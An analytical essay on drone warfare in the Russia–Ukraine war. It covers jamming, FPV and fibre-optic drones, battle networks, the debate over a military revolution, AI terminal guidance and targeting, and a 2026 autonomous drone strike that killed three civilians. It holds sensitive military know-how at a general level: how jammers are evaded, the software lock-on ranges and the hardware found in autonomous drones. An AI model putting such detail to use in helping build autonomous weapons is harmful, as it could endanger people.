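# Drone warfare in the Russia–Ukraine war as a case study for military AI

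## Drones and radio jamming in the first two years, 2022 to 2023

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Both armies have since used drones, most of them small uncrewed aircraft, in far greater numbers than in any earlier war. The war is a useful case study for military AI because both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to steer ordinary drones, and a drone whose software can finish an attack by itself depends much less on radio. Autonomy is therefore an advantage, at least in theory, but very little of it reached the front in the first two years. People still chose the targets and usually steered the drones as well.

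Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and pulled back around the end of March 2022. They then attacked in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, behind enormous artillery barrages. That autumn, Ukraine retook a large area around Kharkiv and the west bank of the Dnieper at Kherson, and after that the front hardly moved. Russia took the town of Bakhmut in May 2023, and Ukraine's counteroffensive that summer gained little ground. A static front suits artillery and gives crews time to set up jammers.

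### Three types of drone

Stacie Pettyjohn directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. In *Evolution Not Revolution*, Pettyjohn (2024) sorted the war's drones by whether they were built for soldiers or for the civilian market, and by whether the user expects to get them back. She concluded that drones had brought an evolution in warfare rather than a revolution. She did no fieldwork in Ukraine and relied on published studies, press reports, social media videos and interviews with officials and experts, so her figures call for some caution.

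The best-known military drone in early 2022 was the Turkish TB2, a large aircraft with laser-guided bombs. Ukraine's 24 TB2s did well for about ten days because Russian commanders, afraid of hitting their own planes, had restricted the use of air-defence missiles. Once the Russians switched their defences on, they shot down most of the TB2s within weeks. The military drones that lasted were smaller, cheaper and mostly unarmed. Russia's Orlan-10 costs $87,000 to $120,000 per system, works up to 120 km out and flies too high for shoulder-fired missiles. By 2023 Ukrainian crews often let an Orlan pass rather than use a scarce missile on a drone that Russia could easily replace.

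Commercial drones were mainly quadcopters (small four-rotor aircraft made for photographers), especially the Mavic 3 from the Chinese company DJI. Soldiers used them to scout and to spot for artillery. The operator watched where shells landed so that the gunners could correct their aim. Some crews also dropped grenades from them, and videos of the attacks spread worldwide. Pettyjohn thinks spotting mattered far more than dropping grenades. A howitzer shell carries a much larger explosive charge than a quadcopter can lift, and shells were scarce, so it was valuable to have a drone that helped gunners hit targets with fewer of them.

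Kamikaze drones destroy themselves on the target. Russia's Lancet-3, at the expensive end of the battlefield versions, costs about $35,000 and reaches about 40 km. It is a loitering munition, meaning that it can circle while it waits for a target, and Russia used it mostly against howitzers and air defences. The Iranian Shahed-136 costs $20,000 to $30,000 and flies much farther, to fixed coordinates. Russia fired more than 1,600 of them into Ukraine between September 2022 and August 2023, often to make the defenders use up missiles. The FPV (first-person view) drone, at the cheap end of the battlefield versions, is a small, fast drone that a pilot steers through goggles showing its camera picture.

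### How jamming works, and whom it hurts

An ordinary quadcopter depends on three radio signals. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, the video link carries the picture back, and satellite navigation, such as the American GPS or the Russian GLONASS, supplies the drone's position. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency as one of these signals, and it works when the noise is strong enough at the receiver to drown out the signal. As a drone flies away from its pilot and towards a jammer, the commands get fainter and the noise gets louder until the link drops.

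The effect of jamming depends on which signal it blocks. An FPV drone that loses its control link falls to the ground. If it loses the video link, it may still respond to commands, but the pilot cannot see where it is going. A drone without satellite navigation drifts off course and may give the wrong position for a target, which makes artillery miss too. Some Russian equipment could also take over a quadcopter's controls.

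Jamming is one part of electronic warfare, which uses radio signals to jam, mislead or locate an enemy's equipment. Locating drone pilots allows an army to kill them. Both armies learned to trace control signals to their source and fire on it, according to CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict*, a paper from another American think tank that draws on interviews with four Western defence experts in March 2025. DJI drones were even easier to trace because DJI itself sold a tracking system, AeroScope, that showed the position of drone and operator from more than 30 km away. Ukrainian developers eventually wrote software to switch the tracking off, and DJI stopped selling the system.

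A jammer disrupts every radio using the targeted frequencies, including those on its own side. Both armies flew the same DJI quadcopters, and neither found a way to jam the enemy's while keeping its own in the air. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (Zabrodskyi et al.), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found that Russian jamming in Donbas in 2022 affected Russian troops about as badly as Ukrainian ones. A year later, *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), also for RUSI, described Russian crews who jammed whatever they could and took little interest in coordinating with their own side. As a result, Russian units had to turn jammers off before they could attack.

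A jammer also reveals its position whenever it transmits. In one case, a Ukrainian special forces team flew a styrofoam kamikaze drone into the antennas of a Russian system. Once the jamming stopped, a satellite-guided rocket hit the tower.

For these reasons nobody could jam the whole front all the time. Zabrodskyi et al. describe continual disruption but only limited denial, because an army can block signals completely only in a small area, or in a large one briefly. They also noticed that a pause in navigation jamming served as a warning, because it often meant that the Russians were about to launch drones or fire accurately. Ukrainian drones could also get an accurate fix during those few minutes. In Donbas in 2022, Russia had up to ten jamming complexes per 20 km of front. By spring 2023, Watling and Reynolds found roughly one major system per 10 km, usually about 7 km behind the line.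 The two counts may not use the same unit, and the later one covers a much longer front, so the drop does not necessarily mean that Russia was jamming less. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Russia greatly expanded its electronic warfare in the war's second year.

### Losses and counts

The best-known figure from this period is Ukraine's loss of about 10,000 drones a month in spring 2023. It comes from Watling and Reynolds, and a report carried by UAS Vision, a trade news site, traced it to three unnamed Ukrainian officers, which is thin support for such a widely cited figure. It is also much higher than Russia's own claim a year earlier. CNA (2022), an American research organisation, cited a Russian total of just over 1,400 Ukrainian drones downed by early July 2022, and suspected that even this was inflated. But many more drones were in use by 2023, and a Russian count of downed drones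 would not include those that drifted away and crashed. Most of the 10,000 were commercial or home-built, so it makes more sense to read the figure as a rate of ammunition use than as aircraft losses.

Zabrodskyi et al. reported that about 90% of Ukraine's drones were destroyed between February and July 2022. Quadcopters lasted about three flights on average and fixed-wing drones about six. Drones that survived could still fail, and only around a third of missions achieved anything. Some failed because the target had moved, but more failed because jamming had broken the drone's radio link or disrupted its navigation.

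Quadcopters probably fared worst at Bakhmut. Ukrainian soldiers there told the Guardian in April 2023 that they lost control of their drones after only 500 metres, and some feared that commercial drones were finished as a weapon. The Russians had layered handheld jammers with larger systems and kept moving them. One senior Ukrainian official attributed half of all Ukrainian drone losses to electronic attack.

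Both armies responded to jamming by buying more cheap quadcopters rather than building jam-resistant ones, which would have cost much more and might have failed anyway. Ukrainian pilots looked for gaps in the jamming and kept changing frequencies, and Russian crews sometimes sent up a tiny drone first to see whether it survived. In July 2022, Ukraine's government started a fundraising and training programme called the "army of drones". In its first seven months the programme trained 10,000 pilots but bought only several thousand drones, less than a month's supply at the 2023 loss rate. Volunteers and soldiers' own money covered much of the rest.

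The only actual counts come from WindtalkerX, a sensor made by the American company Edgesource that detects commercial drones and locates their pilots. From June to December 2022, four of these sensors in Ukraine detected 2,624 different Ukrainian DJI drones and 284 Russian ones, a ratio of about nine to one. From October 2022 to March 2023, they detected 3,901 Ukrainian drones and 3,817 Russian ones. Pettyjohn, who got the figures from an unpublished company briefing, takes them as support for other observers' reports that Russia had caught up.

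The two periods overlap by three months, which makes the jump steeper. If the sensors stayed where they were, at most 284 of those 3,817 Russian drones can have appeared before January, so more than 3,500 appeared in a single quarter. Supply probably doesn't explain all of that increase. Three of the four sensors were in Donetsk region, where Russia was concentrating its winter offensive, and the Ukrainian software that hid DJI drones from tracking may have lowered the Ukrainian count. Each sensor reaches about 35 km, on a front of roughly 1,200 km. Elsewhere, Pettyjohn puts Ukraine's early lead in tactical drones at three to one. The direction of the change is believable, but the ratios apply only to the areas the sensors covered.

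In the same data, the 2,908 drones of the first period made 62,743 flights, or about 22 each, well above the three-flight average. Some of the difference must come from place and time. The fourth sensor was in Chernihiv region, which Russian troops had left in spring 2022, and the RUSI average runs only to July of that year. A few skilled crews also raise any average, and one quadcopter flew more than 700 missions.

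### The spread of FPV drones

The first recorded first-person-view (FPV) drone attack of the war dates from July 2022, when a Ukrainian pilot flew a racing drone through the doorway of a house. FPV drones were attractive because they were cheap. Volunteers could assemble one for $400 to $700, while an American Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 500 of them. An FPV drone could carry up to about two kilograms of explosive some 10 km and was fast enough to catch a moving vehicle. Navigation jamming doesn't affect it because the pilot steers by the drone's video feed, but it does need the control link.

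It is harder to say how well the drones worked. Ukrainian operators claimed that they hit about half the time, while Pettyjohn writes that they miss more often than not. The many videos are not a reliable guide to the hit rate, because armies post their successes. A drone that hit a tank usually disabled it at best, and artillery then had to destroy it.

Ukraine used FPV drones in growing numbers in the first half of 2023, including in the defence of Bakhmut. By June, eleven months after Ukraine made the first recorded FPV attack, Russian units were flying the drones regularly, and that summer they used them against the Leopard tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles of the Ukrainian counteroffensive. The parts were on open sale, and Russian volunteers, like Ukrainian ones, set up their own workshops. Until September 2022 the Russian defence ministry had obstructed soldiers who tried to get quadcopters,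 but they got them anyway, with little delay.

Pilots were scarcer than drones. Ukraine's pilot course took a month, and only 60 to 70% of students passed. Russia cut its course to two weeks.

### Delta, Kropyva and Strelets

A drone that finds a target is of little use unless a unit that can fire on it gets the report. A battle network is software that combines reports from drones and other sensors on a shared map and passes targets to the units that fire. Ukraine's battle network, Delta, came from Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group formed after Russia's first invasion in 2014. It shows enemy positions as layers on a map. In this period soldiers entered those positions by hand, using information from drones, satellites, social media and informants, and uploaded drone footage daily. Delta was therefore useful for planning where to look next, but not very useful for hitting targets that were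 about to move.

Kropyva, which soldiers nicknamed "Uber for artillery", did the faster job of helping commanders match guns to targets. It runs on tablets and phones and shows the locations of friendly guns and enemy targets. At best, a Ukrainian battery could fire within 30 seconds of receiving a drone's coordinates. Soldiers entered the locations themselves here too.

Russia's Strelets system was more automatic because it fed reports from several drones and ground sensors into digital fire control. Few Russian units had it at the time of the invasion, and some of those left it in their baggage. Airborne and Wagner troops later used it widely. A Russian unit with its own drone could hit a new target in three to five minutes. In 2022, this took 20 to 30 minutes if the request went through a headquarters, where staff added it to the bottom of a list.

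None of these networks connected a whole army. Ukrainian headquarters had commercial satellite data and an AI program from the American company Palantir for identifying targets, an early case of AI-enabled targeting. They did not share these with the units below them, and those units kept their drone footage to themselves. Decisions were often communicated over WhatsApp and Google Meet.

### Who did what in an attack

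An attack has six steps: find something, identify it, decide to strike, steer the weapon, strike, and assess the damage. Watling and Reynolds describe how Russian assault groups carried out these steps with drones and artillery at the village of Artemivske in December 2022. One drone watched the Ukrainian artillery and another watched the roads that reserves might use, while a third flew ahead of the assault group and a fourth flew above it. An operator who saw a target passed its coordinates to the group's commander, who ordered the attached guns to fire or referred the target to a higher headquarters. This arrangement is a drone stack, in which several separately piloted drones work over one area, whereas the drones in a swarm would coordinate themselves.

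By 2023, a kamikaze drone often carried out the final step of an attack. An Orlan-30 might spot a vehicle, a second surveillance drone might confirm the target and its position, and a pilot would then fly an FPV drone into it. The table compares this attack with two others in which software does more.

| Step | Remote control (typical FPV attack, 2023) | Terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
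| Find | Person watching video | Person watching video | Software |
| Identify | Person | Person | Software |
| Decide | Person | Person, who marks the target | Software, after a person activates the weapon |
| Steer | Pilot, all the way | Pilot, then software for the last stretch | Software |
| Strike | Pilot crashes the drone | Software completes the dive | Software |
| Assess | Person watching a second drone | Person watching a second drone | Person or software |

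Diplomats still dispute where to draw the legal line around the last column, but the practical difference is in the third row. A Shahed flies for hours without a pilot, but a person picks its coordinates before launch, so in this respect it is a cheap cruise missile. Modern anti-tank missiles already home in by themselves after launch, so terminal guidance is not new either, and the newer FPV drone was less automatic than those missiles.

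Watling and Reynolds describe a human observer using Strelets to send a target straight to a mortar crew while the commander looked on. They write that the commander was "on" the loop but did not need to be "in" it. This is easy to misread because people normally use those terms about autonomous weapons. Here the observer bypassed the commander, and no software chose anything.

The makers of the Lancet-3 advertised that it could identify and engage targets by itself, but Pettyjohn found no verification, and Russia's most skilled pilots reportedly flew it. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, still called the claims of full autonomy for the Lancet-3 and Ukraine's Saker Scout exaggerated. By 2023 Ukrainian developers were working on software to lock an FPV drone on to a target its pilot had already picked, so that it could fly on after the radio link broke. The software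 would take over only the last stretch of steering, where a jammer would otherwise bring the drone down.

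## The CNAS verdict of 2024 and how it has held up

Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution* came out in February 2024 but covers the war only up to September 2023, when people were still steering almost every drone. This human control was one of her main reasons for calling the change an evolution. Since then drones have overtaken artillery as the main cause of casualties, so part of her case is out of date. Her conclusion may be out of date too, depending largely on what counts as a revolution.

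### The argument

Pettyjohn took her test from Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst. He defines a revolution in military affairs as a change that makes armed forces dramatically more effective, often by a factor of ten or more, and makes older weapons, methods and organisations obsolete. New technology can't do this alone, because armies also have to work out new ways of fighting with it and reorganise around it. Krepinevich counted only ten such revolutions since the 14th century, according to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*.

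Pettyjohn judged that drones had not revolutionised warfare and that Ukraine showed "at best, the early stages of a revolution". People piloted the drones, in stacks rather than swarms, and battle networks rarely connected them to anyone beyond nearby artillery. Because the drones were small, they did only local damage. Each army soon copied the other's inventions, so neither kept an advantage for long. She also expected little reorganisation during the fighting, since armies at war are busy with immediate fixes.

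The point about copying is weaker than the rest. It explains why drones did not win the war for either army, but a technology can change how wars are fought without favouring either side, as machine guns did in the First World War, when both sides had them.

She admits a gap in her evidence. Armies post mainly their successes, so she used drone videos only to establish that a certain type of drone had attacked a certain type of target. That was sensible, but it left her without an independent estimate of the hit rate.

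### What a hit costs

Her only hit rate came from drone operators, who claimed that FPV drones hit about half the time. At that rate, with drones costing $400 to $700 each, a hit costs $800 to $1,400. A Javelin anti-tank missile costs $368,778. Even if every Javelin hit its target, each hit would cost roughly 260 to 460 times as much as a drone hit.

The operators may well have exaggerated, but that hardly affects this comparison. A hit would cost $4,000 to $7,000 if one drone in ten hit, and $40,000 to $70,000 if one in a hundred did, still less than a fifth of the missile's price.

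Destroying a tank usually takes more than one hit from an FPV drone, though, because the drone carries little explosive. Pettyjohn's follow-up article, *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024), puts it at about 1.4 kg, compared with almost 11 kg in a standard American 155 mm artillery shell. The further hits come from artillery or from more drones aimed at weak points such as the fuel tank. If a tank takes ten hits to destroy, they cost $8,000 to $14,000, and the total is still cheap after adding the surveillance drone that found the tank and the pilots' training.

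She ranked artillery above drones because of its volume of fire, not because of cost. A battery can fire heavy shells in quick salvos and then keep firing. But each FPV drone needs its own pilot, and drones with cheap radios interfere with each other if too many fly in one place.

### Who causes the casualties

This ranking has not held up. In 2023 some analysts attributed 80 to 90% of Ukrainian casualties to artillery. By January 2026 Latvian intelligence was attributing 70 to 80% of the killed and wounded in both armies to drones. This often-cited Latvian figure comes from a single sentence in the Constitution Protection Bureau's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which gives no source or method for it. It is also unclear whether the figure includes soldiers found by a drone but killed by a shell.

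Other estimates are similar. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, credits Ukraine's drone units with more than 80% of Russian casualties, and ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a podcast episode with the military analyst Rob Lee, also gives 80%. These figures may all come from the same Ukrainian tallies, in which case their agreement means little. But inaccurate counting probably can't explain so large a change since 2023. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian army's research centre, finds that drones' main role has shifted from surveillance to strike.

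Drones can cause a large share of casualties without each drone being very effective. The Latvian report puts Russian losses at over 25,000 killed or seriously wounded a month, or about 300,000 a year. Drones' share of that, at 70 to 80%, is 210,000 to 240,000. According to Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine reportedly made and used four million drones in 2025, most of them FPV drones. That works out at five or six casualties per hundred drones.

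Stephen Biddle, a Columbia University political scientist, made a similar calculation for artillery in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) and got about eight casualties per hundred shells. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Latvian count leaves out the lightly wounded, many drones attack vehicles or only carry cameras, and both calculations rest on estimates of Russian losses. Still, the figures don't show a tenfold gain per weapon, and Ukraine's gain seems to come from having millions of drones.

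Some front-line data suggest otherwise. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, cites figures from February 2026 in which FPV units had a "targeting efficiency" of 50 to 60% and artillery 0.5 to 1.5%. Taken at face value, these figures make FPV drones at least thirty times as efficient per shot. But a drone operator published the figures, they cover only one sector, and a drone that hits an empty dugout may count as a success.

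### Movement, infantry and new drone forces

Pettyjohn wrote in 2024 that drones made it hard to mass troops or achieve surprise, and that attacks were difficult but still possible. That was right, and attacking has become harder since. The Latvian report describes both armies replacing massed assaults with infiltration groups of a few people. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that Russian assault teams have two to four soldiers, and that sometimes a single soldier goes forward under a blanket that hides body heat. Russia gained only about 0.4 to 0.7% of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

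The zone where movement is deadly has also widened. FPV drones reached about 10 km in 2023. By early 2025, Pettyjohn herself put the reach of small drones at 10 to 20 km. Zagorodnyuk describes a newer class of "mid-strike" drones that attack depots, command posts and transport routes 30 to 300 km behind the front. If they work as he describes, the effects of drones are no longer local, but he gives no figures for what they destroy.

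Ukraine's thinly held lines are harder to attribute to drones. Drones do make it dangerous to crowd soldiers into forward trenches. But Ukraine was short of infantry anyway, and Zagorodnyuk accepts that the shortage made it adopt drones faster, so causation runs partly from thin lines to drones.

Ukraine reorganised its forces sooner than Pettyjohn expected. When President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced a separate drone service in early 2024, she wrote that it "could be the harbinger of a revolution", but worried that it would make it harder to combine drones with other weapons. Ukraine went ahead, and the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* describes the new force and the spread of drones through every level of the army. According to CSIS, nearly every Ukrainian brigade now has one or two drone battalions, but infantry battalions still outnumber them, with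 three to five per brigade.

### Zagorodnyuk's case for a revolution

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, uses a different test from Pettyjohn's. For him, a revolution occurs when new technology makes established doctrine so unreliable that armies which stick to it can no longer compete. Railways and the telegraph don't qualify, because they transformed supply and command but didn't change the basic logic of the battlefield.

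Zagorodnyuk thinks the doctrine Western armies built after the 1991 Gulf War has failed. They bought small numbers of expensive precision weapons, and planned to win control of the air first and then manoeuvre on the ground under its cover. Cheap drones undermine the case for buying a few expensive weapons, because an army can now have both accuracy and mass, and the defender pays more than the attacker. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, intercepting them cost far more than the drones did. Russia has recently sent almost a thousand long-range drones at Ukraine in a night.

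He argues that control of the air now comes in layers. An air force can dominate the higher altitudes and still be unable to stop drones flying a hundred metres above the ground. Ground troops therefore can't count on moving freely even when their own side has won the air battle in the traditional sense.

Troops can't hide easily either. In 2023 soldiers uploaded drone footage to the Delta network once a day. Zagorodnyuk describes a system that now combines drones, acoustic sensors, electronic intelligence and soldiers' reports, and cuts the time between spotting a target and firing on it to minutes or even seconds. Troops who gather for an attack usually take losses before they meet the enemy's ground forces. Earlier military revolutions mostly helped the attacker, but this one seems to help the defender, at least for now.

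He adds that the pace of change has changed how armies must organise. Ukrainian brigades run their own workshops and modify drones within weeks or days, whereas a Western procurement programme would take years and deliver something out of date. Pettyjohn heard a similar account from a Ukrainian unit that ordered drones no more than a week before a mission.

Zagorodnyuk's figures also come closest to showing Krepinevich's tenfold gain. He writes that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's forces and inflict over 80% of enemy casualties. That is at least 16 times as many casualties per person as the rest of the forces inflict. The comparison is unfair, however, because the rest includes drivers, medics and infantry in trenches that Russian soldiers have to cross open ground to reach.

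Some Western officers and arms makers dismiss all this as a poor country's substitute for an air force. Zagorodnyuk accepts that it began that way, but points out that American forces and Gulf states struggled against Iran's recent drone attacks despite having advanced air defences. This is probably his best evidence, since it comes from outside Ukraine. But it concerns bases and infrastructure, so it is weak evidence about whether a well-equipped army could still advance.

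### The sceptics

Biddle argued in August 2023 that the war's new tools were producing results similar to those of past wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113% of its starting tanks in 1943 (factories kept replacing them), and few people concluded that tanks were obsolete. His figure of eight casualties per hundred shells compares with about three in the Second World War and two in the First, a slow and fairly steady rise. He thinks new weapons do much less damage than they could in theory because armies adapt by jamming guidance signals, spreading out, digging in and hiding.

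He based his artillery figure on the assumption that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties, so we can't learn much from it about the war since. His explanation has held up better, because soldiers creeping forward in pairs are adapting as he would predict. But Zagorodnyuk treats the same small groups as evidence for his own view, arguing that an army that has to attack like this can no longer manoeuvre on a large scale.

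In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues used the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to test three popular claims: that drones favour the attacker, let weak states match strong ones, and end close combat. They rejected all three. They argued that air defences have been so lethal since the 1960s that any aircraft, crewed or not, needs skilled people and expensive support to avoid being found and shot down. Even in Nagorno-Karabakh, which many observers called a drone victory, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers took the key city of Shusha in street fighting, while fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian armour.

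This theory fits the fate of Ukraine's TB2s very well but fits FPV drones badly, because a drone that costs a few hundred dollars doesn't need to survive. The study did not cover FPV drones, but two of its three findings still hold in Ukraine: drones have not favoured the attacker, and infantry still have to take and hold ground. The third is arguable, because a smaller army has held off a larger one with the help of drones, but the larger one flies them too.

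Newer sceptics attribute the dominance of drones to the armies' weaknesses. In a February 2026 War on the Rocks article that revises some of their earlier views, Salinas and LeVay suggest that drones may dominate because neither side can combine infantry, armour and artillery properly. Another War on the Rocks article argues that drones mainly substitute for missing capabilities and have produced a stalemate rather than a new way of war.

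### What is really in dispute

Pettyjohn has never retracted her February 2024 conclusion that drones had not fundamentally altered the character of war, but her language has shifted. A month later she called the question, in many ways, "an academic debate", since drones were profoundly changing tactics either way. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a companion report on Taiwan, uses the phrase "not yet revolutionized". In The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, from early 2025, she said that small drones had "profoundly transformed close combat" but still complemented other weapons rather than replacing them. Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Insights* (2026) reports that by February 2026 she and Molly Campbell were warning that the United States lacked the defences, doctrine and urgency to face enemy drones.

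Much of Pettyjohn's disagreement with Zagorodnyuk is about what "revolution" means. She requires old weapons and organisations to become obsolete, while he requires only that old doctrine stop working, and he says outright that Ukraine still needs artillery and armour. They could accept the same casualty figures and still give different answers. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, writes that cheap drones have transformed the character of war. This is almost word for word what Pettyjohn denied, but their disagreement also depends largely on definitions.

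The factual dispute is whether drones would do the same to an army with a strong air force, plenty of shells and well-trained combined units. If so, Zagorodnyuk is right that Western doctrine is in trouble; otherwise, Ukraine is a special case. No such army has fought in Ukraine, so the war can't settle the dispute.

Pettyjohn also wrote that drones might yet "truly revolutionize warfare" if they became more autonomous and better connected to other weapons. The connections have improved a great deal, if Zagorodnyuk is right about Delta. But he calls fully autonomous weapons immature, and Mandle, a sceptic writing for the US Army War College, thinks any revolution may depend on them. Pettyjohn ranked artillery first because one pilot per drone limits how many drones can attack at once. Software that replaced the pilot would remove that limit.

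## AI guidance and targeting in use, 2024 to 2026

Software has not yet replaced the pilot on most drones, but two ways of keeping a drone on course despite radio jamming have spread since 2024. A fibre-optic cable can replace the radio, or onboard AI can fly the last stretch to the target without a radio link.

### Cable or software

A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands out and the video back, so there is no radio link to jam and no control signal for the enemy to trace. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can break off the attack at the last moment. The main drawback is the weight of the spool, which takes up capacity that could carry explosives or a larger battery and grows heavier with range. The cable can also snag or break. Fibre-optic drones do not ease the shortage of pilots, because each one still needs a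 pilot from launch to impact.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes an onboard AI guidance module that costs around $50 to $100, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. That adds 7 to 25% to the price of an FPV drone at 2023 prices. Soldiers can learn to use such a system in half an hour to a day, whereas Ukraine's course for drone pilots took a month. The main drawback is that nobody can call the drone off once its link is lost.

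Few drones had this software at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

### How terminal guidance works and fails

A drone with terminal guidance flies like any other FPV drone until the pilot marks a target on the video feed. When The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to Bondar's team, flipping one switch drew a red square around a moving truck and handed control to the software. One program then followed the truck through the video while another flew the drone. With some systems, the pilot can still make small corrections if the radio link holds, and the drone finishes the dive by itself if the link is lost.

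This works because many jammers have a short range. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of only 200 to 300 metres around a valuable asset, while the software can lock on from about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions, so the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammed area. Larger jammers are harder to overcome because they may cut the link before the pilot finds a target. Some drones can hold their course across a jammed zone so that the pilot can take over again on the far side.

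The software can also lose its lock when fog, snow or darkness degrades the picture, or when a vehicle drives behind trees. A pilot with a working link could look for the target again, but a drone on its own has little information to help find it. The tracker may instead jump to a similar object nearby. Even a good lock only brings the drone within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily the weak spot.

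Decoys are a different problem, because the pilot often makes the mistake before the software takes over. If a pilot marks an inflatable tank, the drone will hit it. Software that recognises targets might warn the pilot, and Bondar's summary credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage, but she later lists both among the main things that confuse recognition software. Both claims are probably true at different times, since developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its disguises.

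### How much it raises the hit rate

The example below uses made-up figures to show why control matters so much. Suppose a drone has to reach the area, stay under control and aim correctly, and each step depends only on the one before.

| | Reaches the area | Keeps control | Aims correctly | Hits the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers all the way | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | about 22% |
| Software steers the last stretch | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 50% |

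The hit rate is the product of the three chances, so improving the weakest step more than doubles it. If the drone costs $500 and the module another $100, the cost per hit falls from about $2,200 to $1,200. But half of the drones still miss, and even perfect control would only raise the hit rate to 56%.

Bondar writes of a much larger gain, with autonomous navigation raising the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. To reach that rate in the example, control and aiming would each have to succeed about 95% of the time. That is possible, because the software also helps with aiming, but it would be difficult in bad weather against an enemy who uses decoys.

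Nobody seems to have measured these rates, at least not in public. Bondar relies on several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed that the rates were correct. Some of these companies sell the product. She gives no number of missions and doesn't define success. If the figures count only drones that got close enough to lock on, for example, they leave out many of the failures.

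The report's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It describes the gain as three- to four-fold, but a rise in the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% is an increase of 3.5 to eight times. Front-line operators also told Bondar's team that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50% of the time. For them the gain would be 1.4 to 2.7 times, which is closer to the made-up example. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the headline figures but took them from the same report, so it adds no independent support. Terminal guidance very likely helps, and it should help weak pilots most, but the size of the gain is still unclear.

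### Finding targets in the video

AI-enabled targeting can also happen away from the drone. Ukraine's armed forces now collect tens of terabytes of video, photos, sound and text a day. Delta, Ukraine's battle network, sends the resulting information to the phone or tablet of almost every unit commander.

Delta includes a live-streaming system called Vezha. Its software ranks drone feeds that show fighting or troop movements above feeds of empty fields, so that analysts know where to look. When Bondar wrote, people still did most of the classifying and logged most of the sightings on the map. Because computing power was limited, the team used automatic detection after a flight only for the footage that people find hardest to analyze, such as small objects filmed from high up.

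Other programs work on sound and text. Zvook is a network of listening stations, costing about $500 each, that covers around 20,000 square kilometres. It recognises drones and missiles by their noise and usually puts them on Delta within 12 seconds, with a reported false-positive rate of 1.6%. Griselda extracts locations and equipment from chat messages and intercepted Russian calls. Its founder estimates that it cuts the human labour needed by 99%.

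AI guidance and targeting depend on training data, which goes out of date quickly. In 2022 a volunteer team, later called Avengers, trained models on footage from roadside cameras to recognise Russian vehicles. After the Russians left northern Ukraine, the cameras recorded far fewer of these vehicles, and the team had to start again with drone video, in which the same vehicles look smaller and appear from different angles. Volunteers and companies labelled the new images using common rules. The team also kept a separate test set, with tanks under nets or hidden in bushes, to check that its models worked on images they had not been trained on. Several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model.

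Ukraine lets approved companies train their own models on selected footage inside a protected system. By May 2026 it was using this access, which few other countries can match, to attract foreign partners. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying after a meeting with the head of Palantir that partners would get "real data from a modern war" and Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner.

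Officially, a person still decides whether to strike. Bondar found that Ukrainian forces kept engagement decisions for humans, who could override the software. That may be true at headquarters, but it is harder to reconcile with terminal guidance, because that software is meant to work after the drone has lost its link, when the pilot can't override it.

Russia has been giving front-line units its own battle network, Svod, after trials in late 2025. Both armies claim that their software offers options and that a commander makes the choice. Marina Miron of King's College London thinks it is "impossible to find out" how far this is true, according to *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. She adds that commanders under time pressure often do what the AI suggests. In those cases, the commander is approving a strike selected mostly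 by software.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a small Russian kamikaze drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Ukraine says that Russia began testing an autonomous version over the south-eastern city of Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. On 6 July, a group of about six flew in without transmitting any radio signals. One headed for a petrol station, crashed into a wall nearby and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

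Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that nobody had been steering the drone (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). According to the article, Russian operators had programmed it to fly to that petrol station, and once it was close, its software chose which object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Bondar told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

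Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, small commercial machines that cost a few hundred dollars, in Molniya wreckage from the city. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal. The computer's memory was not encrypted, and investigators reported finding in it pictures of the terrain along the route and code for recognising certain kinds of object, including propane tanks.

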